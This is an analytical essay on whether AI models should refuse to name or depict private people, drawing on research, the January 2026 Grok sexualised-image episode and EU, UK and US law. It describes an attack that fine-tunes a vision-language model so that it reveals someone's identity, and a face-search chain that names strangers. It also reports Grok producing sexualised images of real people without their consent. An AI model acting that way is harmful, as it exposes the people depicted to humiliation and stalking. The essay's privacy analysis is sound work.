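# Should AI Models Refuse to Identify or Depict Private Individuals?

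## What counts as identifying or depicting a private individual?

Generative AI models answer questions about text and photographs, and produce images, video and speech. Many requests concern real people, and most people are private individuals, meaning they have no public role that would lead strangers to expect to know their name or face. Developers have to decide how a model should respond to such requests, and possible policies range from refusing all of them to refusing none.

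Four examples show the range of requests to identify or depict someone. Someone photographs a busy street and asks a model who the woman at the crossing is. Someone pastes in the posts of an anonymous forum account and asks who writes them. Someone uploads a cracked, faded portrait of a grandparent and asks for a clean copy. A pupil uploads a picture of a classmate and asks for the same face in a new scene, which might be a birthday card or something the classmate would hate.

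The street photograph and the forum account involve identification, which means linking a face, voice, text or scene to a particular person's name or other unique details. The portrait and the classmate involve depiction, which means producing an image, video or voice that viewers would take to be a particular real person. A user who asks for a name doesn't have it yet, whereas a user who asks for a likeness of a private individual nearly always knows who that person is and usually has a photograph. Identification therefore mostly exposes people to strangers, while depiction mostly exposes them to people they have met. A rule that works for one can be useless for the other. For example, refusing to name the classmate protects nobody, because the user is in the same class and already knows the name.

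A model can identify someone who is not famous, even without seeing a face. *MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can combine details about invented people, scattered across several images and texts, into one profile. Identification does not strictly require a name either. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), which describes an early model that could read images, applies the same refusal to questions about whether two photographs show the same person as to questions about who someone is. Describing someone only as "a man in a red coat, laughing" does not identify him.

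Depiction also has borderline cases, because its definition depends on what viewers believe. If an image generator invents a face for a real person's name, the picture resembles no one in particular, but people who have never met that person may still take it for a real likeness.

### How the models work

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. One part converts the image into lists of numbers, which a language model processes along with the question to write the answer piece by piece. OpenAI trained GPT-4V in two stages, as is common. The model first learned to predict the next word across a very large collection of text and images, much of it from the internet. If a face appears repeatedly beside the same name in this data, the model can learn to connect the two. Reinforcement learning from human feedback then made the model more likely to give the kinds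 of answers that human trainers preferred. A developer can use this second stage to train the model to withhold the name.

A diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise. During training the developer takes a picture, usually in compressed form, and mixes it with more and more random noise. In the notation of Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues (2026), in *PIU*, the mixture at step t is

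z_t = √ᾱ_t · z_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where z_0 is the compressed picture, ε is the noise, and ᾱ_t shrinks as t grows, so that the picture fades and the noise takes over. A network receives the mixture, the step number and a condition, which is normally the user's prompt after a text encoder has turned it into numbers. The network learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step. The condition steers the process through parts of the network called cross-attention layers. Many systems also make each prediction twice, with the prompt and without it, and exaggerate the difference so that the result follows the prompt more closely.

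The condition can come from a reference image instead of words. The user supplies a photograph, and the generator copies the person in it. One way to pass that person's appearance to the generator is a face embedding, a list of numbers that a recognition network computes from a face so that two photographs of the same person give similar lists. ArcFace, a widely used recognition network, produces 512 numbers per face. Software then scores the similarity of two lists from −1 to 1. *Unmasking Face Embeddings* (Rubab, Tong and Ross, 2026) reports that, on one set of celebrity photographs, ArcFace scores averaged 0.49 for pairs showing the same person and 0.08 for pairs showing different people. Scores in both groups spread widely around those averages, so any cut-off will misclassify some pairs.

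An embedding does not contain a name, so ordinary recognition software can name a face only by comparing it with a gallery of known faces. *Seeing Candidates at Scale* (2026), a study of politicians' pictures on Instagram, describes the usual procedure. The software finds each face and returns the closest match in the gallery, or labels the face "Unknown" if that match is not close enough.

### Where knowledge of a person comes from

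A system that names or depicts someone gets its information from its trained weights (the numbers inside the model that training sets), material the user supplies, or outside tools such as web search or face search. The weights contain very little information about most private people.

In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many pictures of a person an image generator must be trained on before it can imitate their face. They took 400 celebrities and 400 politicians, estimated how often each appeared in the training data of three early Stable Diffusion models, and looked for the count at which generated faces start to resemble the real ones. For two of the models, this threshold was 234 pictures for politicians and 364 for celebrities. For the third, it was 369 and 527. These estimates come from comparing different people, because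 repeatedly retraining a model would have cost far too much. The number of pictures also isn't the only factor. One person with 706 pictures was imitated poorly, perhaps because only six of them showed that person alone. Still, few private people have several hundred captioned portraits on the open web.

*NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested four image generators on 1,269 names from English Wikipedia, some world-famous and some obscure, each paired with a similar invented name ("Jodie Foster" with "Jolie Fuster"). Given a famous name, a model often draws the right face, and draws it consistently. Given an unfamiliar name, it draws a plausible face based on the gender and ethnicity the name suggests, and the face varies more between attempts. The researchers used these patterns to tell real names from invented ones without using a photograph of the person. On the generator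 where the method worked best, it classified about 90% of names correctly for the more famous half of the list. For the least famous tenth, it did about as well as chance on all four generators.

The obscure people in the study all have Wikipedia articles. Someone without one would probably be even harder for a model to depict, but the study included no such people, and its four generators date from 2023 and 2024.

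Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, probed 15 language models for facts about 200 people and found that they also memorised more about people with a larger presence on the web, and that larger models memorised more. Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, let 303 EU residents check what GPT-4o, a 2024 model, produced when given their full names. It got gender right 94% of the time and native language 77%, but it got occupation right for 2 of 30 people, place of residence for 7 of 24, and employer for 1 of 7.

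GPT-4o seems to have inferred many of its correct answers from people's names. Its accuracy was 50% for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28% for those who thought it did not. Inference may not explain all of its success, because it also did fairly well on less common traits such as blue eyes. Since Staufer found more memorisation in bigger models, GPT-4o's poor accuracy on jobs and addresses may understate what its successors have memorised. But a person's name, gender and probable native language are not enough to find where they live.

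Naming a face from a model's weights alone has the same limit. Rubab and colleagues showed that a simple mathematical conversion lets a general image-and-text model name the person represented by a face embedding without a gallery of faces, but they demonstrated this only for well-known people.

None of this protects the classmate, because the pupil supplies the photographs. Cancino Estrada and colleagues describe several methods of personalisation, which means making a generator reproduce a new person from a few photographs. Early methods searched for a new embedding to represent the person, or trained the generator further on the photographs. Later methods add an adapter, which extracts features from a photograph and feeds them in through the cross-attention layers, with no new training for each person. Arc2Face, which generates only faces, replaces one word of a fixed prompt with a face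 embedding of 512 numbers. A generator would have needed hundreds of pictures of a face in its training data to memorise it by accident, but a user can get it to reproduce that face by supplying a handful, sometimes only one.

Material that users supply can also be used to identify people. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4V could pick a person out of several pictures using a reference image, in effect a gallery of one. *DP^2-VL* (2026) describes a more harmful version. An attacker collects photographs someone has shared on social media, fine-tunes a vision-language model on them with captions that reveal who the person is, and puts the altered model online. Anyone who later uploads a new photograph of that person and asks who it is may get the answer.

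Tools such as web search matter most when a model is asked to identify a stranger in the street or the person behind an anonymous account. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave a model descriptions of 338 users of the forum Hacker News, with names and other direct identifiers removed, and let it search the web. It correctly named 226 of them, and 90% of the names it offered were right. These users had linked their forum accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, so they were easier to identify than people who take care to stay hidden. Even so, because it could search the web, the model did not need to have memorised who they were.

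Face search does the same job for photographs. In June 2026, Mehrotra and Cameron reported for WIRED (*Privacy concerns grow as security researchers allege Meta’s smart glasses contain code*) that Meta had put face-recognition code for its smart glasses into a phone app. The feature, which Meta called NameTag internally, would identify people the glasses captured. Meta had not switched it on, and it removed the code a day after the report, according to Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026). By then the app was on more than 50 million phones. A language model connected to such a tool could name passers-by even if its weights contained no information about them.

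### Private is a matter of degree

When OpenAI tested whether GPT-4V would identify people, it sorted them into celebrities, public servants and politicians, semi-private individuals, and private individuals. These groups are a reasonable start, but the boundaries between them are unclear. Alper and colleagues measured fame by how often people view a person's Wikipedia page. Across about 190,000 biographies, the logarithms of the view counts roughly follow a bell curve, with no gap to mark where public figures stop. The measure also reflects what readers of English Wikipedia look up, so someone well known in one country can appear obscure.

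Fame only partly determines whether someone is a private individual. The definition depends on whether the person has a public role, and the difficult cases are those in which someone has fame or a public role but not both.

A model's ability to recognise someone is a poor test of whether that person is public. A local official has a public role but little fame, so a model using this test would probably treat the official as private. Yet residents can fairly expect to know who chairs the planning committee, and it would be silly for a model to refuse to discuss the chair's votes. The same official on a beach with family is much closer to a private person. A witness to an accident, or the unlucky subject of a viral clip, is famous for a week and has no lasting public role, but the pictures stay online for years. A celebrity's child may appear in thousands of photographs without having chosen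 public life, and a model using the test would wrongly treat the child as public. Verma and colleagues found captions in training data that named a film star's mother, some of them on pictures she does not appear in.

A dead grandparent in a family portrait was never a public figure and can't consent, but they also can't be stalked, and the person asking often has the best claim to speak for them. Restoring a damaged photograph also adds little that the family hasn't already seen, though that wouldn't be true of making the grandparent deliver a speech.

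Privacy depends on the detail as well as the person, so the same person can have a stronger claim to hide a home address than a job title. Google receives about 47,000 requests a month from people in Europe to remove web addresses from search results for their names, and Staufer notes that 84% come from private individuals. Requests about political or professional information succeed in roughly a third of cases at best, while requests about matters such as a home address or sexual orientation succeed about half the time or more.

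### Where a system can decline

Developers can intervene at five points. They can leave people out of the training data, for instance by stripping personal details or removing duplicate pages. They can alter the weights afterwards so that the model no longer produces a particular person's face or facts about them. They can train the model to refuse, as OpenAI did in the second stage of GPT-4V's training. They can filter the model's inputs and outputs. OpenAI's system extracted text from uploaded images and scored it, so that users could not get around the restrictions by putting a forbidden question in a picture. Finally, they can set account rules on who may use a feature and what happens to people who misuse it.

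The first two points act on what the weights hold, which isn't the main problem for most private people. Deleting every picture of the classmate from a training set doesn't remove the photograph on the pupil's phone, and a search tool can fetch pages that the model may never have seen in training. As a partial exception, Cancino Estrada and colleagues altered Arc2Face so that a chosen person's face embedding produces someone else's face, but the developer has to know in advance whom to remove. Refusals, filters and account rules can act on the request wherever the information comes from, so private individuals have to rely mostly on them for protection. But filters and account rules exist only where a company runs the model as a service, so they don't apply to anyone who downloads the weights and runs a private copy.

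## What harm is done, and how much of it can refusal prevent?

Naming a stranger is a different kind of wrong from inventing a picture of a classmate. The best-known account of the first wrong is in the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 article "Privacy as Contextual Integrity" and her 2010 book *Privacy in Context*. On this view, information always moves within a setting, such as a clinic, a school or a street, and each setting has norms about who may pass on what, about whom, to whom and on what terms. Patients tell doctors about their illnesses on the understanding that the doctors will keep quiet, so a doctor who tells a patient's employer breaks the norm even if what they say is true. Contextual integrity means that information flows by the norms of the setting it came from. It doesn't require secrecy, because those norms allow plenty of information to be shared.

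This is why "it was all public anyway" is a poor defence of naming the woman at the crossing. Her employer's website may print her name under a portrait, but passers-by see only her face, and visitors to the website don't learn where she is. A model that matches her face to the portrait gives a stranger her name while the stranger is still within reach of her.

Norms can be out of date or protect the wrong people, and a new technology may not have any yet. Nissenbaum starts from the older norm and gives it up only where the new flow of information serves the setting's purposes better. There is still a lot of room to argue about when that is true. For example, someone who wants to know who keeps following them home has a decent case for breaking the norm.

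Contextual integrity is less useful in the classmate's case, because a fabricated picture need not contain any true information. If a pupil puts her face on an invented body, viewers learn nothing about her body, and they may know the picture is fake. The objection has to rest on a separate claim, that people have a say over how others use their recognisable likeness even when nobody is deceived. Other people know and deal with someone largely through her face. A realistic fake shows her in a scene she had no part in, and she has to live among the people who saw it. In January 2026 a woman found a sexualised picture of herself on X and wrote "I didn't give you my permission", a complaint that holds whether or not anyone believed the picture was real.

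In a 2020 paper, the philosopher Carl Öhman raised a difficulty for this view, called the pervert's dilemma. Most people think it is wrong to make a sexual deepfake of someone without their consent, and most think a private sexual fantasy is permissible. Yet if the picture never leaves its maker's computer, it is hard to say how the two differ morally. Öhman looks for the difference in the practice of making deepfakes as a whole, which overwhelmingly targets women, rather than in the single act. A simpler answer is that a picture, unlike a fantasy, can leak. A person's claim to their likeness can't be an absolute veto, because that would rule out even a rude cartoon of one's boss. The claim is strongest when the picture is realistic and sexual.

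### Grok in January 2026

The woman's picture came from Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owned X. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026), a report for the broadcaster DW, describes a new feature that let users alter photographs on X. Users asked Grok's account to remove the clothes of women and children in ordinary photographs, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual poses, and the account posted the results publicly. Interest surged on 31 December 2025, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

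*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times article, gives the fullest account. An analytics company's data showed that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. The reporters ran two AI models on 525,000 of the 4.4 million images, one to find pictures of women and one to judge whether a picture was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the images Grok posted in that period, about 1.8 million, were sexualised pictures of women.

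The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. It counted images of men and children as well as women, and treated underwear and swimwear as sexual. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images met that standard, or about 3 million when scaled up to the 4.6 million images Grok made in the period. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts the rate at 190 a minute.

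The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to the widely repeated estimate of 23,000. Because that count is small, sampling error alone could put the total anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The 3 million estimate has little sampling error but depends heavily on what counts as sexualised, since many of those pictures show someone in a swimsuit. Neither estimate measures consent, and some users, like Musk, were altering pictures of themselves.

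AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covers more than 20,000 images and puts public figures at 6%. The other 94% must include little-known influencers and faces that belong to nobody, so the share of private individuals is smaller than that. Still, Conger and colleagues saw many people who appeared to be everyday users of X.

On 3 January Fatimah quoted a post from Grok's account admitting "lapses in safeguards", though a chatbot's post isn't clearly a statement by the company. On 8 January X limited image creation on X itself to paying users, and the number of images dropped. About a week later X said it would no longer let anyone prompt Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that the account then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece bathing suits.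 Grok's separate app and website kept making sexual images in private. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation still found explicit AI-generated material on the platform.

xAI could have prevented most of this without knowing who anyone was. A rule against undressing real people in photographs works the same way for a film star and a shop assistant.

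Regulators opened cases within weeks. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, written in May 2026, lists a European Commission investigation into whether X had assessed the risks before launch, and data-protection inquiries in Ireland and the UK. Several governments, including those of India, Indonesia and Malaysia, opened their own inquiries, demanded removals or temporarily blocked Grok. European authorities treated the pictures as possibly unlawful processing of personal data. That charge, like the likeness argument, can apply even if nobody believed the pictures were real.

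In the UK, the communications regulator Ofcom must gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and hear the company's reply before making a final decision. Its case covers the spread of images on X but not xAI, because the law limits Ofcom's power over standalone chatbots, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026). The case was still open in October (Ofcom, 2026), when Ofcom narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content and complaints, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. Ashley St. Clair, a writer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York in January over images of this kind.

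### Models built to imitate particular people

Unlike Grok, many image generators run on the user's own computer. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, counted the versions of such generators that people had adapted to imitate a specific person and shared online for download.

Researchers collected every model that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image generators and add-ons. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads in total. Four in five were LoRAs, small add-on files that adjust a generator without retraining all of it. Many uploaders said they had used as few as 20 photographs, and according to one tutorial, a good home computer could produce results in 15 minutes. The researchers also took 15,349 versions of two popular generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux, from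 Civitai and a second site, Hugging Face. They excluded rarely downloaded versions and read the names and descriptions of the rest by hand. Just over 2,000 imitated an identifiable person, and 96% of those people were women.

The researchers made no pictures, so they can't say what people did with the downloads. Only 0.2% of the models tagged "Celebrity" were also tagged "nude", but 14.5% were tagged "sexy". Uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit tags, because the site banned sexual depictions of real people.

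Searching by a "Celebrity" tag is also a bad way to find models of private individuals, because a pupil who builds a model of a classmate has no reason to publish it, least of all under that label. Even so, the researchers found a model of someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* had earlier reported that a Civitai user offered a reward for a model of a private person with no significant presence online.

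Cases in schools give a better idea of who the private victims are. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) cites reports since 2023 from nearly 90 schools in 28 countries of students using AI tools to make sexual images of classmates.

When the Oxford researchers looked at Civitai's rules, the site said that "everyone has the right to their own likeness", but in practice it allowed models of real people as long as the sample pictures on display were decent. In May 2025, Civitai announced in *Policy Update* (2025) that it would remove every model and image of a real person, including private individuals, even if the picture was innocent. Civitai said payment companies required the change. New laws also played a part, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

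### Stalking, exposure and wrong names

The evidence on identification consists mostly of single cases. In 2016 users of a Russian message board ran pictures of women from pornographic films through FindFace, a service that matched faces to social-network profiles, and then contacted the women's families and friends. *AI Can Rebuild Blurred Faces, So How Do We Protect People Now?* (anlen and Ivens, 2026) reports that people have more recently used free sharpening tools on blurred pictures to work out which Tinder users had liked them. Depiction makes this harm worse. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) notes that sexual deepfakes often circulate with details that identify the woman, which exposes her to harassment and stalking.

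Misidentifying someone can do as much damage as identifying them correctly, and the person harmed may have no connection to the matter. In January 2026, people online tried to identify a US immigration agent who had fatally shot a woman in Minneapolis. Part of the agent's face was hidden, so they used AI tools to generate a complete one, as anlen and Ivens recount. The hidden features in such an image are guesswork, because the camera never recorded them. The name that soon circulated with the image belonged to men who had nothing to do with the shooting, including the publisher of a Minnesota newspaper.

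Identifications from real photographs can also be wrong. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for shoplifting because face-recognition software had matched an old driving-licence photograph of him to a blurred security image. They held him for about 30 hours.

Even a fairly accurate system will misidentify some people. When Lermen and colleagues used a model to unmask Hacker News users, about 25 of the names it gave were wrong.

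In 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, made naming strangers look easy. They wore Meta's camera glasses and streamed the video to a computer, where software picked out faces and sent them to PimEyes, a public face-search service that returned web pages with matching photographs. A language model inferred a name from those pages, and a people-search site supplied details such as a home address. The students tried it on strangers in public and greeted some of them as though they had met before. They didn't release the code. The demonstration wasn't a measured test, so it gives no success rate.

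The language model in that chain picked out a name from the text of web pages, which is an ordinary request. It never had to recognise a face, so a model that refuses only when someone shows it a face and asks "who is this?" would not have refused.

### Does refusal matter if other tools will do it?

The strongest objection to refusal is that it makes AI models less useful to honest users and stops nobody else, because the tools to do harm are easy to find elsewhere. The students built their system from existing services. PimEyes will search for a face even if a chatbot refuses to. Anyone with 20 photographs and a decent graphics card can train a model to depict a neighbour. People with neither can pay for a "nudify" app, which undresses a photograph they upload. Medeiros and colleagues found links to 54 such services on Reddit, where users earn credits for recruiting others. Marsh, in *Sexualized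 images on X*, describes a post on X that asked readers whether they had ever wanted to see a neighbour undressed.

Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. They reply that small obstacles prevent a lot of harm in aggregate, particularly when many of the culprits are teenagers with little skill. They compare it to film piracy, where removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%. The comparison isn't very close, because a thwarted pirate can buy the film, whereas someone who wants a nude picture of a colleague has no lawful alternative and might either give up or look harder.

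Grok provides more direct evidence. On 30 December 2025, people who wanted nudify apps and downloadable generators could already find them. Then Grok, a mainstream product, offered something similar to everyone, in public, and its image output rose fourteenfold. That jump would be hard to explain if Grok had only been serving people who already used other tools. Some of it was curiosity, and Musk's post advertised the feature. Many of the results were also tamer than what a nudify app produces. But making the feature available by default brings in people who would never have looked for such a tool, and a woman depicted on X is no less humiliated if the person who made the request wasn't serious.

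Many people on the message board 4chan want such pictures but don't make their own. Medeiros and colleagues labelled 282,154 posts from one long-running discussion between June and November 2025, using software checked against human judgements. In 17,702 of the posts, users asked someone else to make a sexual image, and only 62 of these requests got a response. The software misses some replies, so the true number is higher, but most of these people were apparently waiting for a stranger's help. A mainstream chatbot that accepted such requests would have produced the images in seconds.

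People do overcome such barriers. One poster claimed to have built models of every girl they knew just by following the guide that members repost with each new thread. Of 71 named users who began making images during the study, 40 had previously exchanged posts with someone who taught others how to make them. The apps require very little skill, and Kamachee and colleagues cite a count of 24 million visitors to 34 such providers in a single month of 2023. A chatbot's refusal only briefly delays someone who is prepared to search and pay.

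Kamachee and colleagues also compare three generations of Stable Diffusion. The developer filtered sexual images out of the training data for the second generation but apparently not for the first or third. On Civitai, the researchers found 37,075 sexual models built on the first generation, 186 on the second and 19,015 on the third. Those totals exaggerate the effect of filtering, because few people built anything on the second generation. It had about one sexual model for every five others, compared with one for every two others on the first. That is still a real difference, but people who disliked the filtered version could keep using the first.

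### Where people went when sites closed

Civitai's ban is a good test of whether banned models move to other sites, because it removed so many at once. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had organised to save the models and re-uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face. That number is about a seventh of the Oxford count of celebrity models, though other copies may have gone elsewhere. Another host, Tensor.Art, also restricted models of celebrities, and makers began to run short of easy places to put them, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

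Discussion of such resources on 4chan rose in July and August 2025 and then fell back, which Medeiros and colleagues interpret as possible displacement. One user there complained of being unable to find models of two particular celebrities since the ban, so the ban did make some models harder to find.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of AI nudification on 4chan, reports less encouraging results. Users there shared nearly all their sexual AI models through a single archive site. Of the models on that site, 63% had disappeared from their original host at least once and were still available to download. But the researchers collected only working links, which excludes models that vanished for good, so we can't use the figure to estimate how often deletion succeeds.

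The most careful study of displacement is by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-generated ones, without their consent. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down. The researchers studied what happened next on 4chan and two other sites, which they call A and B.

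For each site, they combined the weekly activity of its ordinary pornography sections into a comparison that closely tracked the deepfake section before 28 April. Any gap that opened afterwards is their estimate of the law's effect. To see whether chance could produce such a gap, they repeated the exercise on the ordinary sections, as if the law had targeted them, and ranked the results. Rank 1 means the deepfake section departed furthest from its comparison.

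| What they counted | Average weekly gap | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, posts in the adult requests section | +3,294 | 1 of 10 |
| Site A, deepfake posts | +737 | 1 of 27 |
| Site A, newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 |
| Site B, posts tagged "AI-generated" | +103 | 1 of 51 |
| Site B, newly active contributors of such posts | +11 | 1 of 56 |
| Site B, posts tagged "Fakes" | +17 | 23 of 43 |
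| Site B, posts tagged "Celebrities" | −65 | 8 of 48 |

Activity clearly didn't collapse, but it is less certain that the closure caused the rise. Activity on Site A began to rise in March, before either event, and 4chan was offline for eleven days in April. Image generators were also improving and spreading throughout 2025, which would raise activity in AI sections relative to ordinary pornography even if no one had migrated. The study also doesn't subtract what disappeared with MrDeepfakes, so it can't give the net change.

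The researchers also read 1,000 opening posts from 4chan's requests section and found that 86% asked for sexual deepfakes. Most of the targets seemed to be private people, and posters often described them as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates. These people have the most to gain from a refusal, since the poster already has their photographs and is looking for someone or something to make the deepfake.

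All of this evidence concerns places to share models and pictures, so it doesn't measure what developers would most like to know, which is what people do after a chatbot refuses a request. A community that trades files can move its archive to a new address, and its members have every reason to follow, but someone who idly typed a request under a photograph on X has no community to move with. Refusal probably deters far more of these casual users than a site closure does of committed ones, though this is an inference from the Grok surge and the unanswered requests on 4chan.

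There is even less evidence on naming. Face search still takes a photograph and a visit to a specialist site, and often a payment. Glasses that named people automatically, as Meta's NameTag feature would have done, would remove all those steps. anlen and Ivens, who advise people publishing photographs of witnesses and victims, no longer expect any technique to guarantee anonymity, and instead aim to make identification difficult enough that harm becomes unlikely. Refusing to name strangers can protect the woman at the crossing in this way from someone who is merely curious, but it does much less against someone who is already stalking her and is willing to pay for a face search.

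## What does the law require of those who make models?

The EU, the UK and the United States have no general law on whether a model may name or depict a private individual. Narrower laws cover particular cases and divide responsibility among the company that makes the model, the platform where people share the results, and the user who types the request. One company can have two of these roles, as xAI did when Grok made pictures and posted them on X.

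### Naming a face

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers any information about an identifiable person. Its duties fall on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process the information. A photograph of a face is personal data, but it becomes biometric data only when software processes it in a way that can single out one person. Computing a face embedding for the woman at the crossing to find her in a gallery clearly counts, and Article 9 prohibits it unless an exception applies.

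The most relevant exception is explicit consent. People must give it freely, for a specific purpose and knowing what it involves, and must be able to withdraw it, so walking past a camera doesn't count. Another exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves, but it isn't clear that someone who posts a portrait has also made public the embedding that a stranger later computes from it. In 2024 the Dutch data-protection authority imposed a €30.5 million fine on Clearview AI, which had built a face-search service from billions of photographs on the web.

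Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers scans of face geometry and voiceprints, but not photographs. Before collecting a scan, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release, which can be signed electronically. An employer can make the release a condition of the job, whereas under the GDPR, consent that an employee can't safely refuse usually doesn't count as freely given. The Illinois law has stronger enforcement, because people can sue without proving any further injury and claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case about software that suggested names for faces in users' photographs.

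Both laws require consent before the scan, which is a serious problem for glasses that name passers-by. A company could limit the feature to people who had enrolled, but the software would still have to scan every face to recognize them.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that create or expand face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security cameras. The ban probably doesn't cover a chatbot that only searches someone else's database, though the GDPR still applies to that chatbot.

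How biometric law applies to a vision-language model with no gallery of known faces is less clear. Such a model processes faces along with everything else in a picture, usually for some purpose other than identification. In 2024 a US federal appeals court rejected a claim under the Illinois law by a man who didn't use Facebook but appeared in friends' photographs there. The court held that the "face signatures" Facebook had computed from those photographs fell outside the law because they could not identify him. On that reasoning, a model that describes a man in a red coat isn't collecting biometric data. Even where no statute requires refusal, training the model to withhold names helps its maker argue that the model isn't processing faces to identify people.

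Biometric rules do little to protect anonymous forum users, whom a model can identify from the content of their posts. The GDPR's general rules do apply, because a name attached to an account is personal data. The controller needs a lawful reason to process it, but that reason doesn't have to be consent.

### Making and sharing sexual images

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act mainly binds users and platforms. Its ban on knowingly publishing intimate images without consent took effect on 19 May 2025, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. For a synthetic image of an adult, prosecutors must show that a reasonable person could not tell it from a real one, and that publication was meant to cause harm or did cause it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Someone who makes such an image without publishing it does not commit this offence.

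Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to let people request the removal of nonconsensual intimate images, and to take down the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request (US Federal Trade Commission, or FTC, 2026). The law firm Orrick's guide, *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), puts the civil penalty at $53,088 per violation. The duty to find copies doesn't cover a new picture generated from the same photograph, so the victim must find and report that one too.

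The Act does not require the maker of a generator to prevent any of this. Its definition of a platform mainly covers services that provide a forum for user-generated content, so a chatbot that shows a picture only to the person who asked for it may not count as a platform.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to ban supplying systems intended to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS. It also covers a general-purpose generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the maker has not put reasonable safeguards in place. Fines under the AI Act for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

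The regulation's preamble lists refusal training among the possible safeguards, along with cleaning the training data, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. The maker must also respond when users find a way round them, so a developer that trained its model to refuse but then ignored reports that a reworded prompt still worked would risk breaching the regulation.

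This duty also applies to makers of downloadable generators, although the preamble allows for what a company can reasonably do after an open release. The test is whether a system produces the images "without requiring significant technical modification". The regulation doesn't settle whether that phrase covers a LoRA of a colleague, which changes the generator but takes little time or skill to make.

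The ban is also limited to depictions of exposed intimate parts and sexually explicit activity. The preamble excludes realistic pictures of partly undressed people that show neither, so the ban would not have covered many of the bikini pictures that Grok posted in January.

The ban also doesn't apply to a pupil who uses AI to make a fake nude image of a classmate. The AI Act's duties on users don't apply to people acting for purely personal, non-professional reasons, so whether the pupil has committed an offence depends on national criminal law. A separate EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise such images, but it requires them to do so only where someone makes the image accessible to the public and serious harm is likely.

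England and Wales have the strictest laws for users. Sharing such an image without consent has been an offence since 2024. Since February 2026 it has also been an offence to create one, or to ask someone else to, even if the person who makes it never shares it. Prosecutors don't have to prove an intention to humiliate. A person in London who posts a classmate's photograph on 4chan and asks for a nude version commits an offence even if nobody answers.

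UK platforms must assess the risk of illegal intimate images and remove such images swiftly once they know about them. UK law had a gap in its coverage of tools. Ofcom, for example, had limited power over standalone chatbots. In January 2026 the government said it would use a crime bill then before Parliament to outlaw nudification tools.

### Likenesses that are not sexual

In the United States, the main protection for a person's likeness is the right of publicity, a state-law right to control commercial use of one's name, face or voice. It owes a lot to a private individual, Abigail Roberson. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining right of publicity*, recounts that New York's highest court refused to help her in 1902 after her portrait appeared without her consent on 25,000 posters advertising flour. After a public backlash, the state passed a law the next year that banned using a living person's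 name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent.

That law would help Roberson today but not the classmate, because claimants typically have to show that someone used their identity for commercial advantage, and a pupil who makes a cruel picture isn't selling anything. Even when the picture is used in an advertisement, a private person may recover little. California awards the greater of $750 or actual damages, plus any profits from the use, and someone who has never charged for the use of their image will struggle to prove a lost fee.

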